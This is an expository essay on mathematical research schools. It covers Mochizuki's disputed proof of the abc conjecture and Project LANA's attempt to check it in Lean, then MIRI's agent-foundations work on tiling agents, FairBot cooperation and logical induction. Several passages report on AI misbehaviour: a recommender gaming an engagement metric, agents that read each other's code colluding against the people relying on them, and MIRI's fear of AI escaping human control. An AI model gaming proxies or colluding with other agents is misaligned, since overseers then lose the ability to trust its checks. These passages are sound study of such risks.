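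In 2012 Francis Brown used mixed Tate motives to prove a theorem about infinite sums. Let ζ(a, b) be the sum of 1/(jᵃkᵇ) over all whole numbers 0 < j < k, and define ζ with one exponent, or with three or more, in the same way. Brown proved that every such sum with a finite value is a sum of fractional multiples of those whose exponents are all 2s and 3s. For example, ζ(4), which is 1 + 1/16 + 1/81 + …, equals 4/3 of ζ(2, 2). One can test such formulas numerically on a computer without knowing what a motive is.

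By September 2026 mathematicians had proved the standard conjectures only in special cases. Much of the recent progress concerns abelian varieties, which are shapes of any dimension whose points can be added like those on the cubic curve. Giuseppe Ancona proved the conjecture about signs for four-dimensional abelian varieties. *Standard conjecture of Hodge type for powers of abelian varieties* (2025) extends it to all powers of three-dimensional abelian varieties. A power of a shape is made of lists of that shape's points. Powers need a separate proof because they can contain cycles that do not come from the original shape.

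In August 2026 *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* settled which cohomology classes on these fourfolds come from algebraic cycles, and in September *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds and the Hodge conjecture* extended this to their powers. The September paper also confirms, for powers of abelian varieties of dimension at most four, the standard conjecture that a cycle has zero cohomology class if its intersection number with every other cycle is zero.

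However, Weil had already proved his conjectures for abelian varieties in the 1940s. Grothendieck's plan was meant for varieties in general, and Deligne says mathematicians still cannot construct the cycles it needs for those.

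## Shinichi Mochizuki's circle in Kyoto and the disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Shinichi Mochizuki works in anabelian geometry, a subject Grothendieck proposed in the 1980s. Algebraic geometers everywhere learned Grothendieck's vocabulary within a generation, but few mathematicians outside Mochizuki's circle can use the vocabulary he has developed. In 2012 he announced a proof of the abc conjecture, one of the main open problems in number theory. The anabelian geometers around him at the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences (RIMS) in Kyoto accept the proof. Many experts elsewhere think it has a gap, and by December 2026 neither side had persuaded the other.

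### The abc conjecture

The abc conjecture concerns two positive whole numbers a and b with no common factor, and their sum c. It compares c with d, the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. Usually d is larger than c. For 5 + 16 = 21, the primes are 2, 3, 5 and 7, so d is 210. But for 3 + 125 = 128, d is only 30, because 125 is 5³ and 128 is 2⁷, so the only primes are 2, 3 and 5.

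The abc conjecture concerns positive whole numbers a + b = c with no common factor, where d is the product of the distinct primes that divide a, b or c. As stated in *The ABC Conjecture has not been proved* (O'Neil, 2012), it says that for every ε > 0, only finitely many such triples satisfy c > d^(1+ε). The triple 3, 125, 128 is an exception for ε = 0.4, because d is 30 and 30^1.4 is about 117. Without the ε, the conjecture would be false, because infinitely many triples satisfy c > d. The sum 1 + (9ⁿ − 1) = 9ⁿ gives one for every positive whole number n. Since 9ⁿ − 1 is divisible by 8, whose three factors of 2 count only once in d, d is at most three quarters of c.

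The conjecture has many consequences because it connects addition with multiplication. Suppose xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ for positive whole numbers without a common factor, with n at least 4. The primes that divide xⁿ, yⁿ or zⁿ all divide xyz, so d is less than z³, while c = zⁿ is at least z⁴. Each solution would therefore be an exception for ε = 0.3, and the conjecture implies that there are only finitely many of these. In the 1990s Andrew Wiles proved, by a very long argument, that there are no solutions.

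### Two copies of arithmetic

In August 2012 Mochizuki released four papers on what he calls inter-universal Teichmüller theory, or IUT. Lo's *Mathematician claims to have proved the 'abc conjecture'* gives their length as 500 pages, and the printed version has about 720. The four papers also depend on his earlier papers, which go back to the 1990s. The name alludes to Teichmüller theory, which studies ways to deform the complex structure of a surface. Mochizuki wants to deform ordinary arithmetic in a comparable way.

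The most readable outline of the strategy comes from Project LANA (2026), an international group that has been trying to check the proof. From a triple a + b = c one can make the cubic curve y² = x(x − a)(x + b). The curve has a height h, which is large when high powers of primes divide a, b and c. To prove the conjecture, it is enough to limit h suitably. Mochizuki aims to show that

N·h ≤ h + C

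for some N of 2 or more and some comparatively small C. Then h is at most C/(N − 1).

For a few special curves, an older argument gives such an inequality. Dividing the curve by a suitable finite set of its points produces a related curve whose height is N times as large, and the heights of related curves cannot differ much. Most curves have no suitable set of points, so Mochizuki instead compares h with N·h by raising numbers to the N-th power. This preserves multiplication, since (xy)ᴺ = xᴺyᴺ, but not addition. For example, (1 + 1)² is 4, but 1² + 1² is 2.

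Mochizuki therefore works with two copies of arithmetic that share their multiplication and certain groups of symmetries, but not their addition. He calls each copy a Hodge theater and the connection between them the Θ-link (theta-link). Anyone working in one copy has to reconstruct as much as possible about the other from what the two share.

Project LANA gives a toy example of what such a link can preserve, using the integers and the polynomials in T with coefficients modulo 3. Both systems have infinitely many primes, so one can pair them off, say 2 with T and 3 with T + 1, and match all products accordingly. This matching does not preserve sums, since 1 + 1 is 2 in the integers, which is paired with T, but 1 + 1 is −1 in the polynomials. Greatest common divisors are preserved because they depend only on factorisation. For example, the greatest common divisor of 4 and 6 is 2, and that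 of their partners, T² and T(T + 1), is T. The real theory is far more complicated, and the group warns that its example leaves out many of the important concepts.

### Learning the theory

Go Yamashita, Yuichiro Hoshi, Mohamed Saïdi and others studied the papers, held seminars and wrote surveys, mostly around RIMS. From 2015 the circle and its contacts held international workshops in Kyoto, Beijing and Oxford. Kiran Kedlaya, an American number theorist, recalls in ZEN Mathematics Center's *For the LANA Project Announcement* (2026) that many arithmetic geometers new to the theory made a concerted effort to understand it at the Oxford workshop. He found the workshop enlightening, but it brought no breakthrough.

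Mochizuki wants people to study his theory by working through the original papers in detail, not by rewriting it in familiar terms. Mochizuki (2025) explained in his October *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* that he had written the papers for the anabelian geometers around RIMS. He called this normal practice, since no research paper can also serve as a textbook for people from other fields. He complained that some senior number theorists rework the theory to suit their own taste and end up with a "fabricated version" that has no logical connection to his. In his experience, younger specialists such as Hoshi, Shota Tsujimura and Emmanuel Lepage in Paris understand the theory much better. Lepage told him that he had been able to learn it because he was interested in anabelian geometry rather than in the abc conjecture.

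Mochizuki also describes how communication breaks down. Outsiders will not spend years on the theory until a transparent summary makes them confident it is correct. When told that the logic of the difficult parts is very simple, they reply that such simple logic could not possibly prove abc. The insiders then tell them to study the papers in detail.

O'Neil, a mathematician and early critic, wrote in November 2012 that the author has to convince other mathematicians, who have no duty to try to understand the proof. Mochizuki can reply that he has spent years explaining it and that some mathematicians were convinced, but most of these were already anabelian geometers. Wittgenstein's rule that students stay for a whole term had a similar effect, though the equivalent of a term in Kyoto is several years.

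### From Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12

The dispute concerns one step in the third paper. Each side of the Θ-link has a marked object that Mochizuki calls a pilot. The q-pilot, on the right, represents certain numbers attached to the curve. A direct calculation shows that its size, a kind of logarithmic volume, is −h, ignoring constants. The Θ-pilot, on the left, represents powers of those numbers, and its size is −N·h. The link treats the two pilots as the same abstract object, much as it pairs 2 with T in the toy example.

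Theorem 3.11 gives an algorithm that starts from the information the two sides share. The algorithm loses some information in three ways, which Mochizuki calls indeterminacies, so it does not place the Θ-pilot exactly on the right-hand side. It produces a range of regions where the pilot might be, and in the fourth paper Mochizuki estimates that the whole range has a size of at most about −N·h + C.

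According to Corollary 3.12, the q-pilot is no larger than this range. That gives the inequality Mochizuki needs, −h ≤ −N·h + C. He argues that the algorithm is a second way to calculate the q-pilot's size, "tautologically equivalent" to the direct one, so −h must be among the algorithm's possible results.

Mochizuki's argument compares two calculations, which is like weighing a parcel twice. If a good scale gives 2 kilograms and a cruder method gives only a list of possible weights, the heaviest weight on the list must be at least 2 kilograms, provided that both methods were used on the same parcel. Mochizuki's critics do not see why his two calculations are about the same thing.

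### Scholze and Stix in Kyoto, 2018

In March 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix spent several days in Kyoto discussing the proof with Mochizuki and Hoshi. Scholze won a Fields Medal later that year, and Stix, like Mochizuki, is an anabelian geometer. After the discussions, they published a report, *Why abc is still a conjecture*, arguing that Corollary 3.12 does not follow.

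Scholze and Stix simplified the argument until only the sizes of the pilots remained, as points on copies of the real number line. They drew six copies in a hexagon and compared the two ways around it. The Θ-pilot actually combines several powers, with exponents 1, 4, 9 and so on up to the square of (l − 1)/2, where l is a prime chosen in advance. The average of these exponents serves as N. For l = 23, the exponents run from 1 to 121 and their average is 46. One way around the hexagon then multiplies lengths by 46 and the other by 1, so the six lines cannot all be treated as the same line.

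Scholze and Stix report that Mochizuki told them the two routes agree up to a "blurring" caused by the indeterminacies. They answered that the blurring would have to hide a factor of order l². In the example, allowing for a factor of 46 reduces the inequality to roughly h ≤ h + C, which is true of any number and so proves nothing. Scholze and Stix concluded that "small modifications will not rescue the proof strategy".

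Mochizuki replied that his critics had treated certain objects, including the two Hodge theaters, as identical when they must be kept apart. He agrees that the contradiction arises for anyone who works within a single copy of arithmetic, but his theory uses two copies to avoid this. He compares his critics to people who believe that Pythagoras's theorem states x²·y² = z². They could easily prove that formula false, and even check their proof by computer, but the proof would have no bearing on x² + y² = z².

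The comparison is partly justified. Refuting a simplified argument refutes the original only if the simplification left out nothing that matters. Scholze and Stix wrote that they were confident of this, but did not prove it. Mochizuki says they have not answered his offers to discuss the question further. But a reader can reject Corollary 3.12 without refuting it, because the reasons given for it are insufficient, and many experts who have looked at that page do so.

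### Publication and after

*Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences*, the journal of Mochizuki's own institute, accepted the four papers in 2020 and printed them as a special issue in 2021. Mochizuki was the journal's chief editor but took no part in handling his own papers. Diana Crane's warning about groups with their own journals applies here, and publication did little to reassure the sceptics, who pointed out that the printed version still had the problem raised in 2018. Mochizuki considers the refereeing a real test and says that mathematicians have verified the theory "countless times".

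Taylor Dupuy, Kirti Joshi and others tried to reformulate or explain the theory, and drew criticism themselves. In 2023 the businessman Nobuo Kawakami offered a million dollars for a peer-reviewed paper showing an essential flaw in the theory.

In September 2025 the writer James Douglas Boyd published a critical article about the dispute. He had spent a lot of time with Mochizuki and others at RIMS, according to the blog post *The ABC Conjecture Has Probably Not Been Proven* (2025). Boyd argued that mathematicians are free to remove the labels that keep Mochizuki's copies apart, and that doing so produces a contradiction. Mochizuki replied in his October 2025 report, calling the article "amateur journalism" and a betrayal. He said that Boyd had dismissed the Scholze–Stix manuscript as absurd in their conversations and had never raised these objections with him. Mochizuki also quoted the European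 Mathematical Society's code of practice, under which mathematicians should announce theorems only when they can supply full details in good time. He and his critics each think the other side breaks this rule.

### Lean and Project LANA

Both sides say they want complete and explicit proofs, so a computer might help. Lean is a proof assistant, software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, a user first defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k. Given 2j and 2k, she supplies the number j + k, and Lean checks from the rules of arithmetic that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). If she leaves a step out, she has to write "sorry" in its place, and Lean flags the proof as incomplete. Lean cannot check whether her definition of "even" is the one other people use, so somebody still has to read the definitions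 and the statement of the theorem.

Scholze helped make Lean famous by challenging its users in December 2020 to check a difficult theorem of his. A team led by Johan Commelin and Adam Topaz completed the check in July 2022. Their success gave the mathematician Fumiharu Kato the idea of examining IUT in the same way, and in the autumn of 2023 he began preparing Project LANA, short for "Lean for anabelian geometry". The project also aims to build a Lean library for the rest of anabelian geometry.

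LANA has five core members. Kato, the leader, is at ZEN University, a Japanese online university. Commelin is at Utrecht, Topaz at the University of Alberta, and Kedlaya at the University of California, San Diego. Hoshi belongs to Mochizuki's circle at RIMS. Commelin had always said that Lean was worth trying on IUT only if Japanese experts in the theory took part. About seven younger mathematicians have joined the project. Kawakami, who offered the prize for a refutation, also helps fund it.

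Not all the members were sceptics. According to the statements from ZEN Mathematics Center, Kedlaya had concluded from conversations with experts that the inconsistency Scholze and Stix described came from a miscommunication. He considered the status of the proof unresolved, and promised to use his standing to promote it among arithmetic geometers if the project reached a positive result.

LANA kept its existence secret until March 2026 and did much of its work in intensive meetings it calls bootcamps. At the first, in Kamakura and Zushi in February 2025, the members tried to follow the argument from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, but could not see in what sense one may compare the pilot that has passed through the algorithm with the original q-pilot. They named this obstacle the "wall". In May, in Kelowna, Canada, they worked through the theory's basic objects. In Tokyo in July, they began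 to express the wall as the question of whether two routes through a diagram give the same result. In November, in Zaandam, the Netherlands, they studied new explanations from Mochizuki.

Topaz and Kato sent Hoshi written questions before the next bootcamp, held in San Diego from 16 to 20 February 2026. The group agreed there on exactly which statement it could not prove. Hoshi's task throughout had been to explain the theory to the others. In March he said he had to take seriously that many of them still felt there was "some insurmountable wall", and that he had not yet fully done his job.

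### The compatibility that LANA could not prove

LANA published its interim report in July 2026. The members replaced one of Mochizuki's most elaborate objects, whose name begins with an F followed by four special symbols, with a simpler one that they call a basic prime strip. The basic prime strip is the information that the two sides of the Θ-link share, and it has two parts. One part contains a number line with a marked point that represents the pilot. The other consists of symmetry groups and the numbers they act on, from which one can construct a second number line whose positions represent volumes.

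Finding the size of the pilot requires matching the line with the marked point to the line of volumes. If the basic prime strip comes from the q-pilot, the curve's own numbers give this matching directly. Mochizuki's algorithm gives another by reconstructing the necessary structure from the shared information, and this one depends on the choice of a region S. LANA needs the two matchings to be compatible, meaning that they are the same for some suitable S. LANA's members believe that this would imply Corollary 3.12 and therefore the abc conjecture.

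In his papers, Mochizuki argues for this partly by saying that the algorithm's output is "linked" to its input by an isomorphism, a match that preserves all the structure. But Project LANA points out that any two basic prime strips are isomorphic, so the existence of such a link gives no information. A proof would have to specify the isomorphism and show that it is the right one. ZEN University's summary of the findings, *"Project LANA" Aiming for Computer Verification of IUT Theory* (2026), also describes the original papers as unclear about how to identify one of the algorithm's several possible outputs with the input data.

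Scholze and Stix raised a similar objection. They also located the problem between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12 and traced it to the identification of copies of the number line. LANA agrees with them that the two ways around their hexagon give different results, and that the factor needed to repair this would make the inequality useless.

However, LANA does not think that Mochizuki's argument has to go through the hexagon. Scholze and Stix compared sizes on opposite sides of the Θ-link. As LANA understands the argument, Mochizuki compares two objects on the same side before calculating any sizes. He also relies on the symmetry groups and on the third indeterminacy, which Scholze and Stix did not treat separately. LANA's compatibility is "not manifestly false", whereas Scholze and Stix thought they had found a contradiction. They also doubted that small changes could repair the proof. LANA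 takes no position on this.

LANA withheld a verdict because its members could neither prove nor disprove the compatibility, and they did not know whether the fault lay in the proof or in their own understanding. They describe their collective knowledge of IUT as immature, and they relied on much of the theory without checking it. Many of them hold that the original paper contains no proof that could be formalised, but they did not all agree on this.

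After this result, Mochizuki's supporters can say that independent experts no longer regard the 2018 objection as a refutation, but his critics can say that the same experts spent more than a year on the disputed step, with Hoshi's help and written answers from Mochizuki, and still could not find a proof of it. LANA's experience makes it unlikely that the third paper contains a complete argument for Corollary 3.12 that other specialists can follow, though it is much weaker evidence that no such argument exists.

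### Mochizuki's own work in Lean

In July 2025, Mochizuki attended a LANA conference in Tokyo online, unaware of the project's work on his theory, and became interested in Lean. By October he was calling it the best technology, and perhaps the only one, for freeing mathematical truth from "the yoke of social/political dynamics". He thought the main obstacle was that no professional mathematician both understood IUT thoroughly and could write Lean code.

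*On the Formalization of IUT* (Mochizuki, 2026) describes a five-stage project by Mochizuki, Hoshi, Yamashita and Yang. The first stage covers the step from Theorem 3.11 to Corollary 3.12, the second covers the proof of Theorem 3.11, and the others cover the rest of the theory, the earlier papers it uses and the final numerical estimates. In April 2026 the group was early in the first stage. Mochizuki mainly wants a precise record that nobody can misinterpret, rather than verification, because he considers the logic simple and already sound. He also uses the term "basic prime strip", which comes from LANA, a group outside his school.

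The group's code grew out of an exchange with LANA. After the San Diego meeting, Topaz wrote a skeleton of the argument in Lean up to the disputed point, and Mochizuki's side wrote code to fill the gap. Mochizuki wrote in April that this code had recorded the logic of the final part of the theory "in a nonnegatable fashion", although it was too bare to release to the public. LANA welcomed the code but wrote in July that it still contained many black boxes and had not got past the disputed point. If the disputed compatibility is inside one of those boxes, Lean will accept the code without checking that compatibility. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is the case until they can read the code. LANA's own code may not be public either, since one passage of the interim report announces its release on 17 July and another states that the project decided against publishing it.

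### A separate proof of abc, December 2026

On 7 December 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and many other famous conjectures in number theory. They had worked "heavily heavily" with Claude, the company's AI model, according to Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026). Alpöge wrote that the main difficulty was finding the right definition, and that everything was ready after that. He also wrote that Scholze and his collaborators had reached some of the results first.

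Haberler's *Anthropic matematikçisi Levent Alpöge, Claude'la abc sanısını çözdüklerini iddia etti* (2026) reported that Alpöge had released 41 Lean files. They contain exact statements of the theorems, but each proof consists of the word "sorry". On 8 December the proofs were still unpublished. Alpöge said they would be out soon, and the number theorist Daniel Litt also expected them shortly. This was reasonable, since less than three weeks earlier Alpöge had published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with Claude. The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that proof the next day and declared their "full confidence" in it, as quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

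A proof of the abc conjecture by another route would not show whether Mochizuki's argument is valid, because an invalid argument can have a true conclusion. For example, cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, by a wrong method. Similarly, Poincaré's proof of the Italian geometers' fundamental theorem did not repair Enriques's. A counterexample to the conjecture would have shown that Mochizuki's argument fails somewhere, and another proof would rule out a counterexample. But someone would still have to prove or refute separately that LANA's two matchings agree.

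A separate proof of abc might still affect the school, because many outsiders paid attention to IUT only because of abc. Mochizuki has said that he and the anabelian geometers around him are not particularly interested in the abc inequality for its own sake. They hope to apply enhanced versions of the theory to the section conjecture, a central problem of anabelian geometry. RIMS plans a special year on arithmetic geometry from April 2027 to March 2028, followed in the spring by a workshop on IUT and its formalisation in Lean.

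## Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and agent foundations

Unlike Mochizuki's circle, the group around Eliezer Yudkowsky in Berkeley, California, had no university institute or journal of its own. Yudkowsky, who has no university degree, wrote online about the dangers of artificial intelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, hired mathematicians to work on problems he posed in agent foundations, the search for exact definitions of reasoning, goals and choice for an idealised agent. MIRI made this research a main focus in 2013 and parted with the team in 2024, when the institute's leaders no longer expected results in time to be useful.

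### From speeding up AI to aligning it

*Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) uses a content recommender to show how an AI system can fail to pursue what its makers intend. The makers want the recommender to benefit users, but they score it by the time users spend on the platform, so it can score well by showing content that leaves people angry or anxious. Alignment theorists ask what "benefit" would have to mean for a machine to pursue it, and whether the machine would keep pursuing it after becoming more capable than its makers.

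According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to create smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He then decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what he called the Friendly AI problem.

Over the next ten years Yudkowsky mostly built an audience. He wrote hundreds of essays on reasoning and AI, many of them for LessWrong, a forum he started in 2009. He also wrote a long Harry Potter novel that brought in more readers. The essays gave readers a common vocabulary. A "paperclip maximiser", for example, is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because making them is its only goal.

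Yudkowsky also set the first research problems in these essays. He expected a powerful AI to rewrite its own code, so he asked how it could do this repeatedly without losing its original goal. He also asked how an agent should choose when others can predict its choice, perhaps by reading its code.

### A school without a university

From 2013, MIRI held workshops for mathematicians and programmers and supported local groups that met independently. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein wrote a research agenda that divided the subject into open problems, including Yudkowsky's two. Researchers posted partial results on LessWrong and later on their own forum, where readers could criticise them.

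Soares had come to MIRI through these channels. In December 2013 he posted a walkthrough of one of Yudkowsky's technical papers, and LessWrong's *tiling agents* index page still lists the walkthrough. MIRI hired him in 2014, and he became its director in 2015.

The group was small, had a coherent programme and worked mostly in one office, so it comes close to Geison's definition of a research school. It had research fellows and workshop guests instead of students. Nobody took a degree there, so no outside examiner assessed a thesis.

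Members also liked to make exact statements about ideal agents, even agents that nobody could build. They hoped engineers could later approximate these agents, as statisticians had approximated earlier theories of perfect prediction.

### Why an agent has trouble trusting its copy

Suppose an AI system, A, runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use a fixed set of axioms and rules, T, which includes ordinary arithmetic. A is considering building a faster successor, B, with the same policy and the same T. A cannot predict everything B will do, or it would not need B, so it has to argue in general terms. A would argue that if B opens a certain valve, B must have proved in T that opening it is safe, and therefore it is safe.

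The last step assumes that whatever T proves is true. Let φ be the statement that opening the valve is safe. A needs to prove in T that if T proves φ, then φ. But in 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove this only if T also proves φ itself. So A can rely on B's proof about the valve only if A could have proved the valve safe without B. To trust B in general, A would have to check all of B's possible actions, which is the work it wanted B to do.

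Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that states, "If T proves this sentence, then φ." The proof assumes that T proves "if □φ, then φ". T can then carry out the following argument. If T proves ψ, then T also proves that it proves ψ, and these two results together give a proof of φ. By the assumption, φ is then true. This argument shows that if T proves ψ, then φ, which is what ψ states, so T has proved ψ. T can also prove that it has proved ψ, and φ follows.

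When φ is "0 = 1", the statement "if □φ, then φ" means that T is consistent. Levine notes that Löb's theorem then becomes Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff presented this difficulty in June 2013 as the "Löbian obstacle". They called agents that keep building successors like themselves "tiling agents", because the successors repeat like tiles in a pattern. Giving A stronger axioms than B, such as T plus the assumption that whatever T proves is true, gets around the obstacle. But B then has to give its own successor even weaker axioms, so the reasoning weakens with every generation.

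Today's AI systems do not decide what to do by searching for formal proofs, so they do not face the obstacle in this form. MIRI's theorists studied formal proof because it is the clearest case of reliable reasoning, and a theory of trust ought to work there first. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (Demski 2024) describes the broader question as "when can one intelligence trust another?", which includes people trusting an AI. Abram Demski, a former member of MIRI's team, still works on this problem.

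Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code, cooperates if it finds a proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. To see why, let φ now be the statement that both cooperate. If φ has a proof, both programs will find the proofs they need and cooperate, so arithmetic proves "if □φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, arithmetic then proves φ. Yudkowsky and five co-authors published this result in 2014.

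Outsiders have since checked this kind of argument by computer. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the proof assistant Lean to verify how programs play when they search only for proofs up to a set length. It also settles a match between two such programs that earlier researchers had left open. People who never belonged to the school can therefore test this part of its mathematics, whereas few people outside Mochizuki's circle can follow his theory.

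However, Lean cannot verify whether the programs resemble real AI systems. Duclaux and colleagues are also interested in a danger the cooperation result suggests. Developers may ask AI agents to check on one another, and agents that can read each other's code might cooperate against the people relying on them.

### Prices on mathematical statements

An agent that relies on formal proof cannot assess a statement until it has proved or refuted it. But a mathematician who has not calculated the 87,653rd digit of π can still say that it is a 7 with a probability of about 10%. Ordinary probability theory does not allow this, because it requires that if one statement implies another, the second is at least as probable as the first. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies that it is, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2.

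*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to assign such probabilities. All five authors worked at MIRI. The paper treats a reasoner's beliefs as prices in a market where each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing otherwise. A price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. A slow theorem-prover outputs new theorems every day.

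Traders buy and sell at these prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit, considering every way of assigning true and false that is consistent with what the prover has published so far. A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. Efficiently computable means, roughly, that the number of steps needed to compute day n's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

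Suppose the market kept pricing each share in "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 5 cents. A trader could buy 100 shares for $5, and about ten of them would pay $1 each. The trader could limit its risk by waiting for old shares to pay out before buying many new ones, and still earn more and more. A logical inductor therefore cannot keep that price. If no efficient method predicts the digits better than chance, the price approaches 10 cents.

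A similar argument shows that the price of a statement nobody can refute has to stay above some positive amount, so the market doesn't become dogmatic. If the price sank towards zero, a trader could buy one share at 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. It would never spend more than $1 altogether, but it would own more and more shares, each of which might still pay $1.

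Garrabrant and colleagues also gave an algorithm that produces such a market. It combines the efficient traders into one large firm and limits how much each member can lose. Each day it looks for prices at which the firm can make almost no profit. Such prices always exist because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change. If the firm cannot make unlimited profits, none of its members can either.

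"Logical Induction" derives a long list of properties from the single requirement that nobody can exploit the market. The prices become logically consistent in the limit. If an efficient program can generate a list of theorems, the market learns to price them near $1, often long before the prover reaches them. It also learns what its own current prices are, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference.

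One of these properties, that a logical inductor learns to trust its future beliefs, bears on the Löb problem. Roughly, if it supposes that its later price for a statement will be above 80 cents, it values the statement now at about 80 cents or more. An agent that reasons only by proof cannot trust itself in this general way.

But A still could not use a logical inductor to decide whether to build B. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to statements, but it takes no actions and does not choose which questions to consider. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and no computable rule can determine how long that is. Garrabrant and colleagues wrote of its "abysmal runtime" and called the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". In June 2018 a LessWrong contributor posted "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard", and Demski was still looking for a satisfactory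 theorem in 2026.

Logical induction is the school's best-known result, and people outside MIRI have built on it. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls it the "crown jewel" of research on uncertainty about mathematics.

### Engineering and secrecy, 2017–2020

In 2017 MIRI focused mostly on new research directions that required much more engineering. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would no longer publish its research by default, because it feared that its results might help others build dangerous AI sooner.

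The agent foundations team continued on a smaller scale and still published some of its work. In 2018 Demski and Scott Garrabrant, who is listed first on *Logical Induction*, published *Embedded Agency*, a series of essays restating the team's problems. The essays describe an agent that is part of the world it reasons about, and so is smaller than that world and able to alter itself.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI had published so little about it that outsiders had little basis for agreeing or disagreeing, whereas Zariski could find the Italian geometers' mistakes because they were in print.

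Demski later wrote that his time at MIRI had left him with a "somewhat burned-out feeling" about highly secretive work. The researchers assumed that something would happen if they found a good enough idea, but he never learned what. He also thinks secrecy slowed the research considerably because people working in secret get less feedback, though he adds that some colleagues disagreed.

### MIRI parts with the team, 2024

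MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research in 2023 and explained why in its 2024 strategy update. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed before somebody built AI that would escape human control and kill everyone. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected. In an autumn 2023 poll of most MIRI researchers, the median forecast was that general AI would arrive in nine years.

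Politicians and the public took the warnings about AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. When Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, attended a forum in the US Senate, the majority leader opened by asking everyone for their probability of a doomsday scenario. MIRI's leaders still thought an international agreement to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI was unlikely, but more likely than a technical solution in time.

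In a note to the strategy update, Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed, arguing that research was the institute's greater strength in the longer run and that its experience with agent foundations could help it develop safety standards.

MIRI's *June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of that month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, increasingly doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. MIRI had considered changing the team's focus, or letting it become an independent group that raised its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided on a complete separation. The founders' stated reason was the time left rather than the quality of the team's work, which the newsletter called "stellar".

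Readers immediately objected that a halt to AI is useful only if somebody uses the extra time for alignment research. A MIRI employee replied under the announcement that MIRI's leaders had too little hope for agent foundations in particular to keep supporting it, though MIRI would still sponsor some other alignment research. This position is weaker than the newsletter's, because a long halt would remove the problem of time. Someone helping the team look for a new home at first thought the decision was a serious mistake, but came to think the researchers would do better in an organisation that believed in their work.

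### Demski and his new pupils

The members left to work independently, without an agreed leader or agenda. Demski asked readers to support him with small monthly payments. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) he offered to supervise people on the tiling problem through AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, although he was not paid for it.

Four people worked with Demski in the spring of 2025. According to *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026), he still held the weekly meetings in January 2026, and anyone interested could join. He had funding for 2026 and was raising more for 2027. He planned to take on new mentees that summer through MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

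The project has produced two papers. Demski drafted the first, *Understanding Trust*, in 2024, and two of the four mentees, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport, later became co-authors. It treats changing one's own code as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. The second, *Communication & Trust*, is more realistic in that any action may disrupt the agent's own computation. Demski calls this second paper an incremental improvement.

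Demski now places most of his hope in *Condensation*, a theory of concepts by Sam Eisenstat, another former MIRI researcher. He hopes it will help theorists define agency and alignment so that the definitions still make sense after an AI changes the concepts it thinks with. Outside the group, *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) cites the 2013 paper on tiling agents.

### The dispute over MIRI's record

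Richard Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and OpenAI before taking up agent foundations, has defended the early work in a retrospective on the field. He thinks the proof that FairBots cooperate and the theory of choice that Yudkowsky and others developed both contain very deep insights. He also considers agent foundations the only branch of alignment research that consistently aims at new scientific concepts. Ngo admits that he has an interest in saying so, although he dismissed the subject for his first five years in AI safety. He concedes that nobody has yet built on these insights in a way that makes their depth obvious, so they are hard to distinguish from dead ends.

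Wei Dai, a digital money pioneer who contributed to decision theory, objects to the founders' strategy. He says they planned for years to build a self-improving Friendly AI themselves, with a small team and perhaps a single philosopher. Ngo replies that this plan could fail without doing harm, because the team first had to solve agent foundations, which it never did. This reply addresses whether the plan was dangerous better than whether it showed bad judgement. Dai has good evidence that the founders held this plan around 2013, when MIRI stated it openly. For later years, he relies on the lack of a clear retraction and on what a former employee told him.

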